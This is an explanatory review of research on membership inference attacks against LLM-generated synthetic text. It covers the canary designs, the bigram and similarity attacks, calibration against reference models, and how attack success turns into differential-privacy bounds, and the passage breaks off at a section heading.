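# The Canary's Echo: testing whether LLM-generated synthetic text reveals its training records

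## What is being audited, and what the attacker is allowed to know

Synthetic text is sampled from a language model and released in place of records that an organisation cannot share. For example, a hospital can train an existing model further on its discharge summaries, generate several thousand new ones, and release only those. Researchers elsewhere can then train a classifier on the new summaries without seeing any patient's file. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) lists healthcare records, legal documents and financial transactions among the valuable data that researchers cannot access because of privacy concerns and regulation. *Synthetic is all you need* (Guépin, Meeus and colleagues, 2023) notes that truly anonymous data falls outside the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, so a synthetic corpus that protected its source records could circulate freely.

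No line of the synthetic text corresponds to any one line of the private data. For example, a real film review in the private set reads "very well-written and very well-acted", and the model produces "one of the most enjoyable romantic comedies of the year". This may not be enough to protect the private records. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, showed that it is not enough for tables, although the literature on synthetic tables had often argued that it was. Using only the synthetic table and some background knowledge, an attacker could infer with high confidence that certain unusual people were in the original.

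The same reason applies to text. Training on a record makes the model slightly more likely to produce the word sequences in that record, and this shift affects every synthetic record it generates. Suppose one discharge summary describes a patient as "ambulant but mutinous". After fine-tuning on it, the pair "but mutinous" might appear twice in a synthetic corpus that would otherwise not contain it. Someone who already has the summary might detect this by counting word pairs, even though a reader wouldn't notice it.

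In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much synthetic text reveals about its training records when that text is all an attacker gets from the model. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vancouver in July 2025. Matthieu Meeus had joined the Computational Privacy Group at Imperial College London as a PhD student in 2022, and he lists Microsoft as a second affiliation. Lukas Wutschitz, Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and Shruti Tople were at Microsoft. Reza Shokri was at Microsoft and the National University of Singapore, and had led the 2017 paper that first applied membership inference to machine-learning models.

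### The terms of an audit

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of texts. Here, each training example is a short prompt followed by a record, such as "This is a sentence with a positive sentiment:" followed by a positive film review. The fine-tuned model later generates new reviews when given the same prompt.

A membership inference attack guesses whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, but learning that it was in the data can still reveal something private, as when someone who has a colleague's message discovers that it belongs to the files of an addiction clinic. Auditors, including Meeus and colleagues, also like the attack because a system that withstands it also withstands worse ones, such as the reconstruction of whole records.

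The attack gives each record a score, and there are two usual ways to evaluate these scores. One is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member (a record that was in the training data) scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. If two members score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-members score 0.5 and 0.1, the member scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

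An average of this kind can hide an attack that reliably identifies a few people as members but does little better than guessing on everyone else. Auditors therefore also report the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). For example, in a test with 500 members and 500 non-members, a threshold that only five non-members pass gives an FPR of 1%. If 50 members pass it, the TPR at that FPR is 10%.

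Grades like these can detect leakage that a simple search for near-copies misses. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) describes synthetic versions of a census table that all passed the usual test, which measures distance to the closest real record. But a membership attack on the same tables reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 of the 1,000 records attacked.

Testing real records one at a time is slow. In *Achilles' Heels* (2023), an earlier study of synthetic tables, Meeus, Guépin and colleagues needed between 1.5 and 6 hours of computing per record, or up to 250 days for a table of 1,000 records. They proposed finding the vulnerable records first by ranking all records by average distance to their nearest neighbours. Attacks on the top-ranked records did 7.2 percentage points better than attacks on records picked by older rules of thumb.

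A canary is an outlier that the auditor makes instead of searching for one. The auditor plants this artificial record in the training data to see whether it leaves a trace. One example in The Canary's Echo begins "When in comes times of turmoil... whats on sale". The auditor knows for certain whether the canary is in the training data, and can make it as odd as the test requires.

Oddness has a measure, perplexity, which says how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text X of L tokens (words or pieces of words) t₁ to t_L, it is the exponential of the average loss per token:

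perplexity(X) = exp( −(1/L) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/250, the perplexity is 250, the same as for a random draw among 250 equally likely tokens at each step. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) hid invented sequences in books that their partners then used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. For sequences of 100 tokens, repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 at low perplexity to 0.8 at high perplexity. The attacker in that study could query the model. *The Canary's Echo* tests whether high-perplexity canaries also work best when the attacker sees only synthetic text, and finds that they mostly do not.

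A raw score by itself is weak evidence of membership, since a sentence like "I liked this film" is probable under any model of film reviews. The auditor therefore trains reference models in the same way as the model under test (the target), with known canaries included in or left out of their training data, and compares the target's score for a canary with the average score across the references. This comparison is a better sign of membership than the raw score.

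Differential privacy, finally, is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. Leave δ aside and let ε be 0.69: adding a person to the data can then at most double the probability of any given release. At ε = 8, the setting that Meeus and colleagues try, the factor is nearly 3,000. Smaller values are stricter.

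### The membership game

The audit takes the form of a game between an attacker and a trainer, who holds the private data.

1. The attacker writes a canary, consisting of a text and a label such as "positive". At this point the attacker already knows the private dataset, the base model, the fine-tuning procedure, the prompts and the list of labels for the synthetic records.
2. The trainer flips a fair coin.
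3. On heads, the trainer fine-tunes the model on the private dataset plus a set number of copies of the canary. On tails, the trainer uses the private dataset alone.
4. The trainer prompts the fine-tuned model once for each label on the list and collects the results. These are the synthetic dataset.
5. The attacker receives the synthetic dataset and returns a score. The higher the score, the more confident the attacker is that the coin came up heads.

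A second version of the game changes only the last step. The attacker may query the fine-tuned model for its output probabilities and does not need the synthetic text. This is the model-based attack, and the one in step 5 is the data-based attack. Running both on the same canaries gives an estimate of how much information is lost when the model generates synthetic text.

Stadler and colleagues used a similar game for tabular data, but their trainer drew a new private dataset from the population each time. Here the private dataset stays fixed, so the two possible worlds differ only in the canary and the randomness of training and sampling. This is close to the comparison in the definition of differential privacy, except that the definition concerns a single record and the canary is repeated, 12 times in the baseline experiments. Repetition makes the effect large enough to study, but it means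 the experiments measure the risk to a record that occurs many times.

Each play of the game produces one outcome, member or non-member, and estimating an AUC takes hundreds. Fine-tuning a large model hundreds of times is impractical for most auditors, so Meeus and colleagues play many games at once. They prepare 1,000 canaries, include each in the training data with probability one half, and fine-tune a single target model on the result. About 500 canaries are then members, and the rest serve as controls.

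### What the attacker knows

An appendix to the paper sets out what each attack makes use of.

| Knowledge or access | Model-based attack | Data-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| The private dataset, apart from which canaries are in it | yes | yes |
| The training procedure of the target model | yes | yes |
| The prompts | yes | yes |
| Queries to the target model, returning its predictions | yes | no |
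| The released synthetic text | not used | yes |
| The decoding settings (how the trainer sampled the text) | not used | yes |

The data-based attacker thus lacks only access to the target model. The rest of what the attacker knows is needed for the reference models. The attacker uses the private dataset and the training recipe to train them, and the prompts and decoding settings to generate comparable synthetic text from them. The model-based attacker is strictly stronger, since anyone who can query the target model can also generate synthetic text from it and run the data-based attack.

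An auditor can reasonably assume that the attacker knows the whole private dataset and is uncertain only about the canaries, although this sounds implausible. The auditor usually works for the organisation that owns the data, already has this information, and wants to know how serious a leak could be. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that the imagined adversary should have at least as much power and information as a realistic one. If an attack fails even with these advantages, the same attack without them is unlikely to do better. The result is still only a lower bound on leakage, because a better method might find what this one missed.

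Guépin and colleagues observe that an outsider will seldom have even a comparable dataset, let alone the private one, because medical and financial datasets are scarce and tied to particular places or diseases. This matters legally because the test under the European regulation is which means of identification are "reasonably likely to be used". In their experiments on tables, attackers guessed membership correctly about 77% of the time with a comparable dataset and 62.8% of the time with only the released synthetic table. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

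The gap may be smaller for text. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) compared three attackers: one with only the release, one who also had reference data from the same source, and one who had both and could run the generator. Across 60 combinations of dataset, generator and privacy level, reference data raised the best AUC by an average of 0.009, while the attacker with generator access averaged 0.004 below the release-only attacker. Most of those combinations involved differential privacy or generators that never train on the records, so there was less to find. But even for ordinary fine-tuning without privacy protection, the release-only attacker came within 0.01 to 0.04 of the best on three of the four datasets. These figures overstate how well every attacker would do, because the study reports whichever of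 32 signals worked best in hindsight for each setting. Still, they suggest that the least realistic entry in the table contributes less to an attack's success than one would expect.

### Data, model and sampling

Meeus and colleagues treat three public datasets as private. SST-2 has 43,296 excerpts from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. AG News has 120,000 news articles in four categories. They also take 100,000 records from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

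The Canary's Echo fine-tunes Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The rank sets the number of added weights, which is 10.7 million at the rank of 4 used here. Training lasts one epoch, a single pass through the data, so the model has limited opportunity to memorise a record that occurs once.

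The authors sample as many synthetic records from the fine-tuned model as there are private ones, with the same mix of labels. The temperature is 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and top-p is 0.95, so at each step the sampler considers only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed 95%. This excludes the least likely continuations, which is an obstacle for any canary made of unlikely words. The authors chose ordinary settings to audit the kind of text that an organisation would release. Canaries are 50 words long unless stated otherwise. There are four reference models, and each canary is in the training data of exactly two.

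The Canary's Echo also checks that its synthetic text is useful enough to release, since leakage from useless text would matter little. It trains one classifier (RoBERTa-base, a small language model) on real records and another on the same number of synthetic ones, then tests both on unseen real records. On SST-2, accuracy was 92.3% after training on real data and 91.5% after training on synthetic data. On AG News the drop was larger, from 94.4% to 90.0%. With 500 canaries planted 12 times each, which added about 6,000 records, accuracy on SST-2 was between 89.3% and 91.6%, depending on the type of canary.

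The utility figures may be slightly too high. All three datasets had been public for years when Mistral-7B appeared, so its original training data may have included them. In *SynBench*, Sun and colleagues found that such exposure raised the usefulness of synthetic data by up to 3.4%. The membership results are less affected because the coin flip spreads any earlier exposure evenly over members and non-members.

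## How membership is inferred from the generated text

An attacker who can query the fine-tuned model can score a canary by the probability the model gives to the canary's words after the prompt. An attacker who has only the synthetic text needs a substitute score, and Meeus and colleagues try two. The first is the canary's probability under a tiny language model fitted to the whole synthetic corpus. The second is the similarity between the canary and the synthetic records that most resemble it.

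### Counting word pairs

The tiny model is a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Fitting it only requires counting words and word pairs in the synthetic text. On a conference slide, Meeus and colleagues show this with the canary that begins "When in comes times of turmoil". The probability of "times" after "comes" is how often "comes times" occurs in the synthetic text, divided by how often "comes" occurs.

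Multiplying these fractions along the canary gives the probability of the whole. But if a single pair never occurs in the synthetic text, the product is zero, and most odd sentences contain such a pair. The attack therefore uses Laplace smoothing, which adds one to the count of every possible pair:

P(canary) = Πⱼ ( C(wⱼ₋₁ wⱼ) + 1 ) / ( C(wⱼ₋₁) + V )

Here C is the number of occurrences in the synthetic text, V is the number of distinct words in the vocabulary, and the product runs over all pairs of neighbouring words.

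Take the discharge summary with the words "ambulant but mutinous", and suppose that the synthetic corpus has a vocabulary of 5,000 words. "Ambulant" occurs 100 times, four of them before "but". "But" occurs 1,000 times, two of them before "mutinous". The score of the three words is then

(4 + 1)/(100 + 5,000) × (2 + 1)/(1,000 + 5,000) ≈ 0.00000049

Without the two occurrences of "but mutinous", the second fraction would be 1/6,000 and the score would be a third as large. Two extra occurrences of a pair that already appears 300 times would raise the score by less than 1%. Most of the evidence therefore comes from pairs that would rarely appear in the synthetic text if the canary had not been in the training data.

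The same method works with longer runs of words, where the model predicts each word from the two or three before it. Meeus and colleagues varied the length and got the best results from pairs. A model of single words ignores their order, so it gives the same score to any shuffling of the canary. Runs of three or four words are more distinctive, but so few of the canary's longer runs appear in the synthetic text that nearly all the counts are zero.

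### Looking for similar records

The similarity attack compares the canary with every synthetic record and averages the similarity of the 25 closest. One version uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. "Funny but thin" and "the plot is thin but funny" share three of their six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. The other version uses the cosine of the angle between the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

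Both versions of the similarity attack did worse than the bigram attack. They can only succeed if the model writes whole records that resemble the canary, and it seldom does. Suppose the two occurrences of "but mutinous" fall in unrelated summaries, one about a hip fracture and one about asthma. Neither summary closely resembles the original, so the similarity score barely changes, but the bigram count includes both occurrences. On the film reviews, the similarity attack uses only the 25 closest records, which are less than 0.1% of the synthetic text.

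Mitchell and colleagues similarly conclude from the bigram attack's better performance that a canary's influence on the synthetic text is subtler than a resemblance between whole records. They suspect the influence may not even show up in particular word pairs, because training on a canary could also make related words and topics slightly more common.

### Calibration against reference models

Raw scores are higher for ordinary texts. For example, a summary containing the words "patient was stable" might not have been in the private data. In the same imaginary corpus, "patient" occurs 2,000 times, 500 of them before "was", and "was" occurs 3,000 times, 300 of them before "stable". The score is 0.0027, more than 5,000 times the score of "ambulant but mutinous", so ranking by raw score would put the non-member far ahead of the member.

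The reference models correct for this. The auditor generates a synthetic corpus from each of the four, computes the canary's score on each corpus, and divides the score on the target's corpus by the average:

calibrated score = score on the target's synthetic text / mean score on the references' synthetic texts

Suppose "but mutinous" occurs once in the text from each of the two references trained on the summary, and never in the text from the other two. If all other counts are the same, the references' second fractions are 2/6,000, 2/6,000, 1/6,000 and 1/6,000, which average 1.5/6,000. The target's fraction was 3/6,000. For "patient was stable", the references produce about the same counts as the target.

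| Text | Raw score | Mean over references | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ambulant but mutinous" (member) | 0.00000049 | 0.00000025 | 2.0 |
| "patient was stable" (non-member) | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 1.0 |

With this correction, the member comes first. The similarity scores need the same correction because a canary about a common subject will have close neighbours in any synthetic corpus.

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced the method, called RMIA (robust membership inference attack), for attackers who can query the model. The average in the denominator estimates how probable the record is under models of this kind, whether or not they were trained on it, so half of the reference models should be trained on the record. If one canary were in the training data of three of its four reference models and another in that of only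 one, their averages would differ for reasons unrelated to the target model.

An ordinary attacker needs new reference models for every record, which takes a lot of compute. An auditor who makes the canaries can plan ahead and use the same four models for all of them, but still has to fine-tune those models and generate a full synthetic corpus from each. Mitchell and colleagues avoided this work by running the bigram attack without references, on a single synthetic dataset, but the resulting scores still partly reflect how ordinary each canary is.

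The original RMIA has one more step, which Meeus and colleagues leave out. It compares the record's calibrated score with those of many random records from the population and computes the share that the record's score exceeds by a chosen factor. This helps to set a threshold with a known false positive rate. Apart from ties, it doesn't change the order of the canaries or the AUC, because with one target model a higher calibrated score never gives a lower share.

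The evidence that calibration helps is more mixed for attacks on synthetic text than for attacks on models. For attacks on models, *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) identified the lack of calibration as a core reason for high false positive rates, and found that adding it reduced them without a loss in accuracy. For synthetic text, Sun and colleagues ran the bigram and embedding attacks on unusual real records, with and without calibration. When the text came from a model fine-tuned without privacy protection, the calibrated bigram attack did best on three of the four datasets, and the calibrated embedding attack did best on the fourth, a set of long discharge summaries. But across all their generators and privacy levels, reference data hardly raised the best attack's AUC.

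### Results for standard canaries

In the baseline experiments, Meeus and colleagues planted each canary 12 times. Some canaries were in-distribution, meaning that they resembled the dataset's ordinary records, and others were texts that a language model had written to a set perplexity. Attacks that used only the synthetic text reached AUCs of up to 0.74 on the film reviews (SST-2), 0.68 on the news articles (AG News) and 0.77 on the sentence pairs (SNLI). Attacks with access to the model reached AUCs between 0.89 and 0.999.

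With about 500 members and 500 non-members, an AUC of 0.74 has a margin of error of roughly 0.03, so luck can't explain these results. The synthetic text contains some information about which canaries were in the training data.

The true positive rates show how often an attacker could confidently identify a member. For in-distribution canaries on SST-2, the text-only attack caught 10.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, or about 52 members for every five non-members wrongly flagged. For canaries generated by the language model and given natural labels (ones the dataset already uses, such as "positive"), it caught 4.2%, or about 21 members, compared with five for guessing. These rates are rough because the threshold depends on only about five non-members.

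An attacker who used the threshold behind the 10.4% result to identify members would be right about nine times in ten, but only because half of the canaries are members. If only one in a hundred candidates had been in the data, about nine in ten accusations at that threshold would be wrong. The attacker would then need a stricter threshold or some other reason to suspect a particular person.

### Why the text reveals less than the model

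Meeus and colleagues found that a canary had to occur 8 to 16 times more often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model. At that ratio, the 12 copies used in the baseline experiments expose a canary through the text about as much as one copy exposes it to an attacker who can query the model.

Part of the gap comes from sampling. Suppose that training on a canary makes a word pair ten times as likely, from one in ten million words to one in a million. An attacker who can query the model can measure the change directly. In a synthetic corpus of a million words, the pair would appear once on average if the canary was in the training data, but it would have a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If the canary was left out, the pair would still have a 10% chance of appearing. A single pair is therefore weak evidence, and the attack has to combine the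 evidence from many pairs.

More synthetic text makes these counts more reliable. The attack improved when Meeus and colleagues gave the attacker more than the usual one synthetic record per private record. An organisation that keeps releasing new text from the same model therefore adds to the risk each time.

The larger obstacle is probably that the generated text rarely reproduces the canary's context. From a canary, the model mostly learns which word follows the particular words before it. An attacker with access to the model can supply those words and check how probable the next one is. But the trainer's prompt asks only for, say, a positive film review, and the model will rarely start one with the canary's opening words, so what it learned about the rest of the canary has little chance to appear.

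*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with a related attack. The attacker also sees only text, but can prompt the model with the opening of a record. The attacker collects several continuations and measures how much of the record's real ending they reproduce. This did about as well as attacks that use the model's probabilities, and sometimes better. The comparison with *The Canary's Echo* is loose, because most of the tests concerned pretraining data and some of the benchmarks have members and non-members from different periods. Still, the results suggest that seeing only text is less of a handicap when the attacker can choose the prompt.

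The gap also remains when the text-only attacker uses a better method. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on the Enron emails, with ten copies of each canary, and sampled 100,000 synthetic emails from it. Their stronger attack trains another language model on the synthetic text, but the text still revealed much less than the fine-tuned model did. They sampled without cutting off unlikely words, so the top-p setting in The Canary's Echo can't fully explain the gap.

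Existing theory on when hiding the generator protects privacy covers only linear models with random noise added to their parameters. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) proved that a single synthetic point can leak as much as the model itself if the adversary chooses the generator's input, whereas a few points made from hidden random inputs leak less when the model has many dimensions. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) showed that this protection holds even for an unlimited number of synthetic records, as long as the size of the model's parameters has a fixed bound. The text-only attack resembles the hidden-input case because the attacker knows the prompts but not the random draws. However, nobody has extended these proofs to language models.

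### What leaks

To find out what the bigram attack detects, Meeus and colleagues counted how many of each canary's word sequences appear in synthetic text from models trained with and without that canary. Long sequences are rare in both cases, so the model does not reproduce the canary verbatim. Models trained on the canary generate slightly more of its short sequences, and the increase is spread over the whole canary.

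One canary in the paper is 296 characters long and contains "Embed from Getty Images", a line that websites print under photographs from that agency. The longest passage it shares with any synthetic record is 52 characters. Its bigram loss, the average of −log P per word, was 7.59 on the target's synthetic text and averaged 8.19 on the references' texts. Each word of the canary was therefore, on average, about 1.8 times as probable under the bigram model of the target's text as under those of the references' texts.

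Oddly, though, the two reference models that had trained on this canary gave losses of 8.21 and 8.19, while the two that had not gave 8.18 each. Training on the canary had no detectable effect on the text from the first two, although they were trained the same way as the target. An echo can evidently depend on the training run, or on which records the model happens to generate.

The target may also have written the phrase by coincidence, since it is common on the web. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) calls such matches "phantom disclosures" and estimates how common they are by counting matches between the synthetic text and records that the owner held out of training. A single canary can't rule out coincidence, so the evidence that the text reveals membership comes from the ranking of all 1,000 canaries, where coincidental matches should be as common for non-members as for members.

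If echoes vary this much between runs, auditing one synthetic corpus gives little information about which records the next one will expose. Sun and colleagues observed this with real records under differential privacy, where the most exposed tenth of records changed from one release to the next.

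## How canaries are designed for synthetic text

Auditors usually plant surprising text in a model's training data because training changes a model most where its predictions were worst. If the model gave the correct next word a probability p, training raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.1 for a word predicted with 90% confidence and 0.999 for a word given a one-in-a-thousand chance. In their earlier work on copyright traps, Meeus and colleagues expected models to memorize high-perplexity sequences more easily for this reason, and their results supported this.

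But a model can memorise a canary without leaving any trace of it in synthetic text. Suppose that fine-tuning makes each word of an odd canary ten times as likely in its context, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. An attacker with access to the model would notice the change at every word. But the chance that the model opens a review with the canary's first four words is 1 in 100 million, so almost certainly none of the 43,296 synthetic film reviews will start with them. If the words of a plainer canary go from 1 in 10 to 1 in 8, the model has learned much less about it, but will open about 11 reviews with its first four words, compared with about four without the canary in the training data.

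### The perplexity experiment

To measure this conflict, The Canary's Echo uses the pre-trained model to generate canaries with perplexities from 10 to 100,000. The top of the range corresponds to random tokens. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a uniform guess at each step would give a perplexity of 32,000. Random text has an even higher perplexity because the model assigns most of its probability to sensible continuations. The copyright traps had covered only perplexities up to about 100.

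All the canaries had ordinary labels. The Canary's Echo planted each one four times for the model-based attack and 16 times for the data-based attack. With 12 copies, the model-based attack already reached an AUC of 0.999 on film-review canaries of perplexity 250, which would have left no room to see a rise. Because the numbers of copies differ, the two curves can be compared in shape but not in height.

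The model-based AUC rose over the whole range, while the data-based AUC rose at first and then fell toward 0.5. Meeus and colleagues call this a novel trade-off and conclude that traditional canaries fail for auditing synthetic data. An auditor who planted random strings and looked for them in the synthetic text would find almost nothing and might approve the release.

The rise in the model-based curve may depend on how much the model can learn during fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model at several LoRA ranks. At rank 4, the canaries it memorised best were close to what it would have written anyway. At higher ranks, it memorised odder canaries best, and when all its weights were trainable, it memorised even random tokens. *The Canary's Echo* also uses rank 4, yet its model-based AUC kept rising up to random text. Its model is seven times larger, so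 the same rank adds more trainable weights, which may account for the difference.

### A familiar opening and an odd ending

The authors' solution is a hybrid canary, which starts like an ordinary record and ends strangely. They construct it as follows.

1. Set aside some real records before training, so that the model never sees them in their original form.
2. Take one of these records and keep its first F words.
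3. Let the pre-trained model continue from there until the canary has 50 words. Raise the sampling temperature to make the continuation odder. At a temperature of 2, for example, a choice between two words with probabilities of 80% and 20% becomes 67% and 33%.
4. Compute the perplexity of the whole canary and keep it only if the result is within 10% of the target. For a target of 31, the accepted range is 27.9 to 34.1.

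When F is zero, the pre-trained model generates the whole canary. When F is at its maximum, the canary is a real record, like the in-distribution canaries in the baseline experiments.

Step 4 fixes the perplexity of the whole text, so a more predictable opening requires a less predictable ending. Suppose every word is one token and the first 30 words have a perplexity of 20. For the whole canary to reach 31, the last 20 words need a perplexity of about 60. The Canary's Echo assumes the model memorises canaries of equal overall perplexity about equally well, whatever the length of the real opening. Any difference in the data-based attack would then come from how easily the canary influences the synthetic text.

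*The Canary's Echo* hypothesizes that a familiar opening makes a canary more likely to influence the synthetic text. A model asked for a positive review will often begin with phrases that real reviewers use. If it happens to write something close to the canary's opening, it may continue with some words from the odd ending it learned to follow that opening. A canary that is odd from its first word lacks this advantage, because the model is unlikely to write anything close to its opening.

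The Canary's Echo does not test this mechanism directly, and its counts of shared word sequences suggest that any steering is loose. For canaries with 30 real words and 20 generated ones, the synthetic film reviews contained on average 29.6 of a canary's 49 word pairs when the model had trained on it and 28.0 when it had not. For runs of eight words, the average was 0.1 in both cases. If the model often followed a canary from its opening into its ending, longer runs should be more common after training on it.

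Another, simpler possibility is that real openings contain common word pairs, which occur often enough in synthetic text for the bigram attack to measure small changes in their frequency. The opening would then itself provide evidence, without leading the model to the ending.

### The choice of label

The auditor also has to choose each canary's label. The Canary's Echo gives some canaries natural labels, drawn in the same proportions as in the real records, and others an artificial label, "canary", which no real record has.

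The baseline experiments compared the two with canaries of perplexity 250 and no real opening, planted 12 times each. These are the AUCs of the bigram attack on the synthetic text:

| Dataset | Natural label | Artificial label |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.620 | 0.682 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.654 | 0.672 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.534 | 0.770 |

On SNLI, the audit's success depended on the canary's label. The AUC was 0.770 with one choice of label, far above guessing, but 0.534 with the other, less than two standard errors above guessing. The label made almost no difference to attackers who could query the model.

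The gain is easiest to understand if the trainer also requests synthetic records with the label "canary". About 500 canaries repeated 12 times give the model some 6,000 examples under that label, with no ordinary records among them, so it would produce canary-like text on request. If the trainer requests only the ordinary labels, the artificial label would probably weaken the canary's influence on the synthetic text, because it ties the canary to a prompt that the trainer never uses. In either case, the results for natural labels are a better guide to the risk to an organisation's own records, which all have ordinary labels.

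### Does the hybrid work best?

The Canary's Echo then varied the length of the real opening, using 16 copies of each canary and a target perplexity of 31. The table gives the bigram attack's results.

| Real words at the start (F) | SST-2 AUC | SST-2 TPR at 1% FPR | SST-2 TPR at 10% FPR | AG News AUC | AG News TPR at 1% FPR | AG News TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.673 | 8.1% | 30.4% | 0.692 | 8.9% | 30.9% |
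| 10 | 0.715 | 5.7% | 31.2% | 0.646 | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| 20 | 0.725 | 6.9% | 31.8% | 0.716 | 6.9% | 32.1% |
| 30 | 0.760 | 6.9% | 41.0% | 0.710 | 5.5% | 33.3% |
| All | 0.741 | 10.1% | 40.8% | 0.676 | 3.9% | 31.4% |

The highest AUC on each dataset comes from a hybrid canary, and Meeus and colleagues conclude that hybrids work better for data-based attacks. The table gives no margins of error. Using a standard formula, the standard error is roughly 0.015 for each AUC and about 0.022 for the difference between two, so a gap of less than about 0.044 could easily be due to chance.

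By this measure, only one of the four gains is clear, which is the best hybrid's lead of 0.087 over the fully generated canaries on SST-2. Its lead over real records on that dataset is only 0.019. On AG News, the best hybrid leads the fully generated canaries by 0.024 and the real records by 0.040. Even these small leads are overstated, because each compares the best of three hybrid lengths with a single alternative.

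The dip on AG News is another reason for doubt. The AUC for canaries that start with ten real words is 0.046 lower than for fully generated ones, a larger change than either of the hybrid's gains on that dataset. Either the dip is noise, in which case the gains may be noise too, or a short familiar opening can make canaries harder to detect, which the hypothesis does not predict.

At a false positive rate of 1%, real records do best on SST-2 and fully generated canaries do best on AG News, although rates at this threshold are rough. At 10%, the hybrid does best on both datasets, but its lead on SST-2 is 41.0% to 40.8%, a difference of one member in 500.

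The comparison with real records on SST-2 is also uneven because the canaries differ in length. Film-review excerpts are short, so the real-record canaries there have 30 words, while all the others have 50. The hybrid has 30 real words and 20 generated ones, so the bigram attack can use 49 word pairs instead of 29. In the copyright-trap experiments, Meeus and colleagues found that longer sequences were easier to detect, at least for an attacker who could query the model. Part of the hybrid's small lead may therefore come from its length.

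The number of copies may differ as well. The AUCs for real records, 0.741 and 0.676, are identical to those in the baseline experiments, where each canary occurred 12 times instead of 16. Two separate experiments would agree to three decimals only about one time in fifty, and these agree on both datasets. Both sets of figures most likely come from the same runs. If those runs used 12 copies, the real records had a quarter fewer copies than the hybrids, and using equal numbers could remove the hybrid's lead on either dataset.

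Mitchell and colleagues ran a separate test with more canaries. They took the first 30 tokens of held-out Enron emails and had a 12-billion-parameter model write 30 more. They accepted endings with a perplexity between 28 and 110, a range they chose because it had worked well in *The Canary's Echo*. They planted 3,000 of these hybrid canaries ten times each and kept another 3,000 as non-members, then did the same with real emails and with random tokens.

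At a false positive rate of 10%, the bigram attack without reference models caught 13.7% of the hybrids, 10.6% of the real emails and 10.9% of the random sequences. Guessing would catch 10%, so all three signals were weak. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the hybrids may have done better because their designers had this attack in mind.

Mitchell and colleagues' stronger attack also detected more hybrids than real emails, 17.2% compared with 12.3% at a false positive rate of 1%. This is better evidence than the original table that hybrids work better than real records as canaries. It does not show that the familiar opening is responsible, because the experiment did not match the two kinds of canary for perplexity, and canaries that a model wrote at high temperature with no real opening did even better.

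*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide to producing synthetic data with differential privacy, nevertheless repeats the hybrid design and the reasoning behind it without testing either.

An auditor who follows the recipe has to put real private text into the canaries. With F at 30 and 16 copies, the first 30 words of someone's record enter the training data 16 times, and repetition makes text easier to detect. Mitchell and colleagues cite this as a drawback of canaries built from private records. They prefer fully generated ones, which an auditor can inspect and repeat without exposing anyone. The auditor could instead train a second model only for the audit and never release its output, but that would require another fine-tuning run and would test a different model from the one that produced the released text.

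## How the result changes with differential privacy, real records and stronger attacks

An audit gives only a lower bound on leakage, since a better attack might find more. Differential privacy provides a unit for that bound.

### From attack success to a lower bound

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and "the attacker names this record as a member" is one such outcome. Its probability is the true positive rate if the record is in the training data and the false positive rate if it is not. The definition therefore requires

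TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

An auditor who has measured both rates can solve for ε:

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

On the film reviews, the bigram attack by Meeus and colleagues identified 10.1% of the real-record canaries at a false positive rate of 1%. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(10.1), or about 2.3. A training procedure that guaranteed ε = 1 for these canaries could produce such rates only by chance.

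The rates could reflect luck, because they come from about 50 members and five non-members. Using the pessimistic ends of their 95% confidence intervals, about 7.5% and 2.3%, lowers the bound to about 1.2. Each canary also occurred 16 times (or 12, if these figures come from the baseline runs). A guarantee of ε for one record weakens to 16ε for 16 copies, so a bound of 2.3 for the whole group implies only 0.14 for a single record.

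The number of canaries also limits what an audit can show. Even if an attack correctly classified all 500 members and all 500 non-members, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.7%. The audit's lower bound on ε would then be about 4.9, which is too low to refute a claim of ε = 8.

### The test at ε = 8

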